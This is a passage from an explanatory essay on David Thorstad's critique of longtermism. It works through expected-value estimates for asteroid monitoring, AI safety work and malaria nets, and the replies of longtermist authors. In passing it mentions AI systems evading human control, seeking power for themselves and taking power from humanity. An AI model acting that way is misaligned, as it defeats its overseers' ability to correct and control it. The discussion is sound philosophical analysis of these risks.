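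The model also covers only extinction, but AI might instead lead to a permanent dictatorship. Thorstad thinks high extinction risk would also lower the value of preventing such a dictatorship, because it would probably not last long. But he accepts that someone who thinks extinction is unlikely and other permanent catastrophes are likely could still have a good case for longtermism.

### Could AI itself end the danger?

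Many longtermists reply that if people survive the arrival of advanced AI and it shares their aims, it could protect them from every later threat. Thorstad at first declined to answer this argument in detail. He told Pierson and Gibert that nobody had set it out in a paper, and that the longest written version he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two.

He gave a fuller answer in October 2025, when Jacob Haimes, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, interviewed him. An AI that could eliminate nearly all existential risk would need extraordinary abilities, and Thorstad said that people who expect such an AI are relying on a singularity story, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In "Against the singularity hypothesis", which PhilPeople dates to 2025, he argues that this hypothesis rests on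 poorly supported assumptions about growth. He told Haimes that other researchers have built models that support the opposite conclusion.

The reply may need less than he suggests. If risk can stay high for three centuries and the gain still exceeds 1,000 centuries, AI has a long time to become good enough at preventing pandemics and wars, and it could get there by steady progress. But the longtermist still needs to claim that the risk then falls to almost nothing and stays there.

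The singularity story requires both AI systems that do AI research and progress that keeps accelerating. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company could automate most of its research without speeding up for long. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that social scientists do not generally expect accelerating returns from research. Even very rapid progress wouldn't show that AI will keep people safe for thousands of centuries, and it could just as well make the present more dangerous.

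### Evidence of danger and evidence that a career helps

Thorstad contrasts AI with asteroids on how well people understand the danger, so better evidence about AI could weaken the contrast. Any observation of an AI system evading human control makes the danger less theoretical. But nobody can use such observations to work out how likely AI is to cause extinction, whereas NASA has estimated how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

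Even conclusive evidence that AI is dangerous would not show how much safety research reduces the risk, or how much one more researcher would help. Astronomers working on the asteroid survey could count the objects they had found and estimate how many were left. AI safety has no comparable measure of progress, so a graduate has to rely mostly on judgement to estimate what their own work would achieve.

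### Thorstad's position in late 2025

In the October 2025 interview, Thorstad told Haimes that he thinks existential risk is much lower than many people in the field believe. He agrees with longtermists that the future matters, but not that improving it is the most important thing to do now. He would like donors to spend less on existential risk and more on poverty and disease. He also objects to people using "AI safety" to mean mainly preventing extinction, because he thinks this draws money and attention away from problems such as the military use of AI. He said he has held grants from funders who take existential risk seriously, including Open Philanthropy.

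He was reluctant to make forecasts about AI, and criticised both sceptics and enthusiasts for making them. He said sceptics often claimed that AI would never do something that it then did six months later.

His next project was a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which he was still working on at the time. PhilPeople's list of his publications has no entry for it. He plans to combine many modest objections instead of looking for a single fatal one, and to end with a case for focusing on the short and medium term. He described the strategy to Pierson and Gibert as "shedding zeros". Longtermists may begin with an advantage of ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. When he raises an objection, they often reply that their case can survive losing a few. He thinks it can survive each loss separately but perhaps not all of them together.

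## How longtermists have replied

Longtermists have published little that answers *The Scope of Longtermism* directly. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether any leading organisation or longtermist had responded to Thorstad beyond forum comments. A commenter, trammell, explained that most of the few people who had worked on the case for longtermism had since moved on to questions about AI. Trammell also gave the fullest reply to *The Scope of Longtermism* itself. Most of the other replies defend premises that Thorstad doubts, or argue that AI safety work is worth doing even if he is right.

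### One good option is enough

Trammell thinks Greaves and MacAskill refuted the paper before Thorstad wrote it. Anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which both work on the threat from asteroids. If the donation does enough good in the long run, it doesn't matter how rare such options are among everything else the donor could do.

"Enough" here means more than twice as much good as the best short-term charity. Suppose $4,000 can save one life through that charity, or the equivalent of more than two lives in the far future through asteroid monitoring. The best use of the money, whatever it is, must then be worth more than two lives. Short-term benefits can account for at most one of these, so most of its value lies in the long term.

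Greaves and MacAskill supply the estimate. They put the remaining chance of a collision with an asteroid at least 10 km across at 1 in 150 million over the next century. They assume that such a collision would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, that a warning would cut that risk by a twentieth, and that finding nearly all the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion. Each $100 then lowers the risk of extinction by

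1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 100/1,200,000,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹

With 10^24 future people, their main estimate, this comes to about 300,000 lives. It falls to 0.3 lives on their low estimate of 10^18 and 0.00003 on their most restricted estimate of 10^14. Malaria nets save 0.025 lives for the same money. So asteroid monitoring saves about 11 times as many lives as nets on the low estimate, but nets save about 900 times as many on the restricted one. The two save the same number of lives if there will be roughly 9 × 10^16 future people.

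This is a good reply to the later versions of Thorstad's paper. He accepts that Congress may have been right to fund the asteroid survey for the sake of the far future, but doesn't explain why a donor today is in a different position. In 2021 he didn't need to, because he made an exception for donors who could choose any cause. The reply doesn't apply to someone who has to spend a budget on childhood blindness, since they can't fund asteroid monitoring.

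Other commenters in Mathers's thread objected that few longtermists give to asteroid monitoring. Karthik Tadepalli complained that longtermists were defending work on AI with an example that doesn't resemble it. Trammell answered that nearly all longtermists think some other work is even better, and that Greaves and MacAskill chose asteroids because the benefit, though small, is easier to estimate. Trammell claimed only to have rebutted Thorstad's paper, and was not defending work on AI or even longtermism. That is a fair answer about the paper, but it doesn't address Tadepalli's complaint. A graduate can accept that some long-term project does more good than malaria nets and still have no reason to think that AI safety research does.

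Another commenter, David T, disputed the estimate, arguing that asteroid monitoring may already have all the money it needs. David T added that if AI is as dangerous as many longtermists believe, the future that monitoring protects is smaller than it looks, and that AI may make today's telescopes irrelevant in a few decades. Trammell called these objections reasonable but said that Thorstad doesn't make them in his paper.

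How much AI weakens the case for asteroid monitoring depends on what happens after the danger from AI has passed. Suppose there is an even chance that AI destroys humanity's future before an asteroid could, and that otherwise AI takes over the search for asteroids after 30 years. The first assumption halves the value of a donation, and the second removes about 70% of what is left. On the low estimate, the advantage over bed nets falls from 11 to about 1.7, just below the required factor of two. On the main estimate, monitoring is still more than a million times better than nets. But if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, only about 50 billion future lives are at stake, and monitoring is nearly two million times worse than nets.

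Trammell also questioned Thorstad's evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because without the bombs the two cities might have grown well beyond their pre-war populations. A city can regain its old size and still be ten years behind where it would have been, and it may stay that far behind.

### How long a benefit has to last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a model to test a worry close to rapid diminution. He addresses the general objection that nobody can predictably influence the far future, so he defends a premise of longtermism but doesn't answer Thorstad's paper.

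Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits after that. To keep his estimate of this increase deliberately small, he supposes that humanity could raise the probability of survival by at least one percentage point if it spent all its working time for a thousand years on the effort. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that time, which gives an increase of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

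Later events can cancel the benefit. Civilisation might survive the first thousand years and then destroy itself, in which case the earlier rescue no longer makes a difference. Or another intelligent species might have replaced us anyway. If such events happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the benefit is still there after *t* years is e^(−rt). For a civilisation that stays on Earth at its present size, the expected benefit is

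p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, which is about p × v / r when *r* is not too small

Here *p* is the increase in the chance of survival and *v* is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion years of healthy life. The integral runs for 500 million years, after which the Earth may be too hot to live on. With these figures, the $1 million buys about one extra hour of healthy life for each year that the benefit lasts. The benefit would have to last 83 million years on average to match the health programmes, so *r* must be below about 0.000000012 per year. Tarsney thinks this requirement is very demanding.

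The result is much better for longtermists if people settle other stars. In his cautious version, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million people. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, so a benefit that lasts longer is worth far more. Existential risk work is then the better option if *r* is below about 0.000135, or roughly one cancelling event every 7,400 years.

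Nobody knows *r*, or whether people will ever leave the solar system, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities instead of choosing the most likely one. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is a millionth or less. Those chances alone make the existential risk work at least 47 times as good as the health programmes. If he adds small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of digital minds around each star, the figure rises above 100 billion.

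But almost all of that value comes from extremely unlikely outcomes. Tarsney says the advantage could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and he is uneasy about basing a decision on such small chances. These probabilities are also hard to estimate. One reviewer of his paper suggested that the most extravagant scenarios might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their contribution altogether.

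A longtermist can avoid relying on tiny probabilities by claiming that AI safety work is more effective. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 million spent on it lowers existential risk by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times the increase in the chance of survival that Tarsney assumes. If that effect carried over to survival for a thousand years, the work would beat the health programmes even if humanity stayed on Earth and an event that cancelled the benefit occurred every 170 years or so. The case for AI safety therefore depends less on space settlement than on how much the work reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

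Tarsney also sets aside the possibility that the work does harm. He assumes that longtermists and their critics disagree mainly about whether anyone can predictably improve the far future, not about harmful side effects. If a project raises the chance of catastrophe, *p* is negative, and the more valuable the future would be, the worse the project is. So his model is a better answer to rapid diminution than to washing out.

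Ryan Greenblatt used similar reasoning in Mathers's thread against another of Thorstad's arguments, that birth rates fall as countries grow richer, so longtermists expect too many future people. Greenblatt replied that a very large population is not vanishingly unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no clear group opposes them. He also expects natural selection to raise birth rates eventually.

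### How many decisions longtermists need

Even if Thorstad is right about most decisions, longtermists may not have to give up much. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal longtermism from expansive longtermism. The minimal view is that, for the sake of the far future, philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should put much more effort into existential risks from technology. The expansive view is that the far future determines which option is best in nearly every choice anyone makes.

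Greaves and Tarsney think the usual argument for longtermism supports only the minimal view, because many decisions don't include an option that would do much for the long-term future. A transport minister can't give the bus budget to AI safety researchers, and someone choosing breakfast has no option comparable to a nuclear treaty. The minimal view is compatible with Thorstad's claim that few decisions are longtermist ones, and it still applies to a graduate like Adam. Greaves and Tarsney thank Thorstad for comments on a draft, but they don't discuss his paper.

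They also consider how the expansive view might be true. According to the "many levers" argument, the far future depends at least slightly on things like economic growth, education, population and social norms, and nearly every choice affects one of them. A nutritious breakfast makes someone more productive, which adds slightly to growth. If 10^30 or 10^52 future lives are at stake, even that effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes.

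Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, since nobody knows whether the stakes are large enough to make up for such weak effects. They also say that faster growth might be good or bad for the far future, and that the reasons on each side probably don't cancel exactly. But a person who can't tell which side is stronger can't tell whether eating the nutritious breakfast would help or harm the far future.

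The size of the stakes also affects how long the case for a career lasts. Greaves and Tarsney work through an example in which the world spends 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk and each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. If the next dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as it would for people in extreme poverty, the world should spend a little under 0.25% of its income on it. If the next dollar does 10,000 times as much good, the world should spend about 71%. On this model, once spending has grown tenfold, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. A 10 to 1 advantage over helping people in extreme poverty would then be gone, while a 10,000 to 1 advantage would have shrunk to 1,000 to 1.

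Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest a different way to widen the scope. They argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individual actions, because institutions affect many people and tend to last. The United States Constitution, for example, still constrains decisions more than two centuries after it was written. But they think this argument works best over the next few thousand years. They say longtermists who aim to influence the next million years by preventing extinction arguably need the time of perils hypothesis.

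### Unknown options and unforeseen outcomes

Greaves and MacAskill respond to option unawareness by proposing to fund research. If research is likely to find a project that does more good than malaria nets, and later donors or governments will act on the findings, funding it may be the best use of money even if no known project is better than the nets. Society could also invest the money until a good option appears. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 for the city of Boston, and by 1990 the fund had grown to almost $5 million. Greaves and MacAskill say that to refute longtermism, a critic would have to show that nothing we can do now has much effect on the far future, and that it is nearly certain nothing ever will.

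Franklin's fund shows that money can last for two centuries, but not that the people who inherit it will know how to improve the next thousand years. Paying for research also assumes that studying the far future makes people better at influencing it, which Thorstad doubts.

Greaves and MacAskill have a stronger reply to the narrower claim that unknown options undermine known ones, since their argument requires only one good option. But a known option can have consequences that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages who backed the violent spread of Christianity because the benefits of science hadn't occurred to them. To handle such cases, the two add a "catchall" to the calculation, which stands for every possibility the chooser hasn't considered.

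The catchall is hard to value. Suppose that a project's foreseeable effects save 100 lives in expectation, and there is a 1% chance that it also has an unforeseen effect on 100,000 lives. In expectation, the project saves 1,100 lives if that effect would save those people, but loses 900 if it would kill them. A surgeon can estimate how often unexpected complications arise by looking at past operations, but longtermists have no record of projects whose effects they have followed for a thousand years.

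Greaves and MacAskill could reply that malaria nets have unforeseen long-term effects too. That is true, so unawareness gives no special support to short-term charities, but the reply doesn't restore the case for favoring longtermist ones either. If nobody can say whether the unforeseen effects of AI safety work are good or bad, a confident estimate of its long-term value has to leave them out. Longtermists' funding of OpenAI illustrates how work meant to make AI safer can have effects its backers didn't want.

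### Counting only people alive today

AI safety work can also be defended without appealing to the far future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes because of the benefits to their present citizens, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts. Most of Thorstad's paper is irrelevant to this defense, since the work does not have to benefit people a thousand years from now.

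Suppose that $1 billion lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation at $1,250 each, less than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. At the 0.001 points that Greaves and MacAskill assume, each life would cost $12,500 to save, and nets would be cheaper. The costs are equal at about 0.003 points.

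Nobody has good evidence on which figure is nearer the truth, and the direction of the effect matters just as much. If the $1 billion has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls by 90% and the cost per life rises from $1,250 to $12,500. Thorstad's worry that safety work may backfire therefore applies even to someone who considers only the next few decades.

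Mathers wrote that 80,000 Hours had "effectively gone all in on AI risk", partly for longtermist reasons, though he allowed that AI safety might be worth funding even if only present lives counted. MacAskill doubts that people who care mainly about the present and people who care mainly about the far future would choose the same projects. He has called any agreement between them fragile because it could end as the field receives more money or the evidence changes.

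### From extinction to who controls the future

Longtermists have also begun to change their minds about which AI risks matter most. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a shift towards dangers that might leave everyone alive, above all a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She attributes the shift partly to AI systems understanding human aims better than many people expected, and partly to AI advancing steadily enough for some people to plan how to control it.

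MacAskill replied to her that AI safety was never mainly about extinction. He thinks that if AI takes power from humanity, the human species will probably survive, and that AI will settle space whether or not it does. He cares about who or what guides that future. He estimates a less than 1% chance that something happens by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. He also surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, just ahead of AI systems that seek power for themselves, though he warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased.

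If MacAskill is right, the case for AI safety work based on present lives is weaker than it looks. He thinks humanity has perhaps an 80% chance of surviving a loss of control to AI. If nobody dies in those cases and everyone dies in the rest, spending $1 billion to lower the chance of losing control by 0.01 percentage points would cost $6,250 per life saved, which is more than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. Survivors might still be much worse off under AI control, but a count of lives saved leaves that out. Most of the remaining case for the work would depend on how well the long-term future goes.

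That brings back the worry about washing out, which Hutchinson shares. Extinction is permanent, but she has a strong intuition that the effects of most other changes fade, often within years. AI might change this. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and she notes that advanced AI could plausibly make people immortal. But new technology has upset the balance of power many times, and she expects AI to bring a great deal of new technology very quickly. She now gives somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, and worries that she is doing so partly because other longtermists are.
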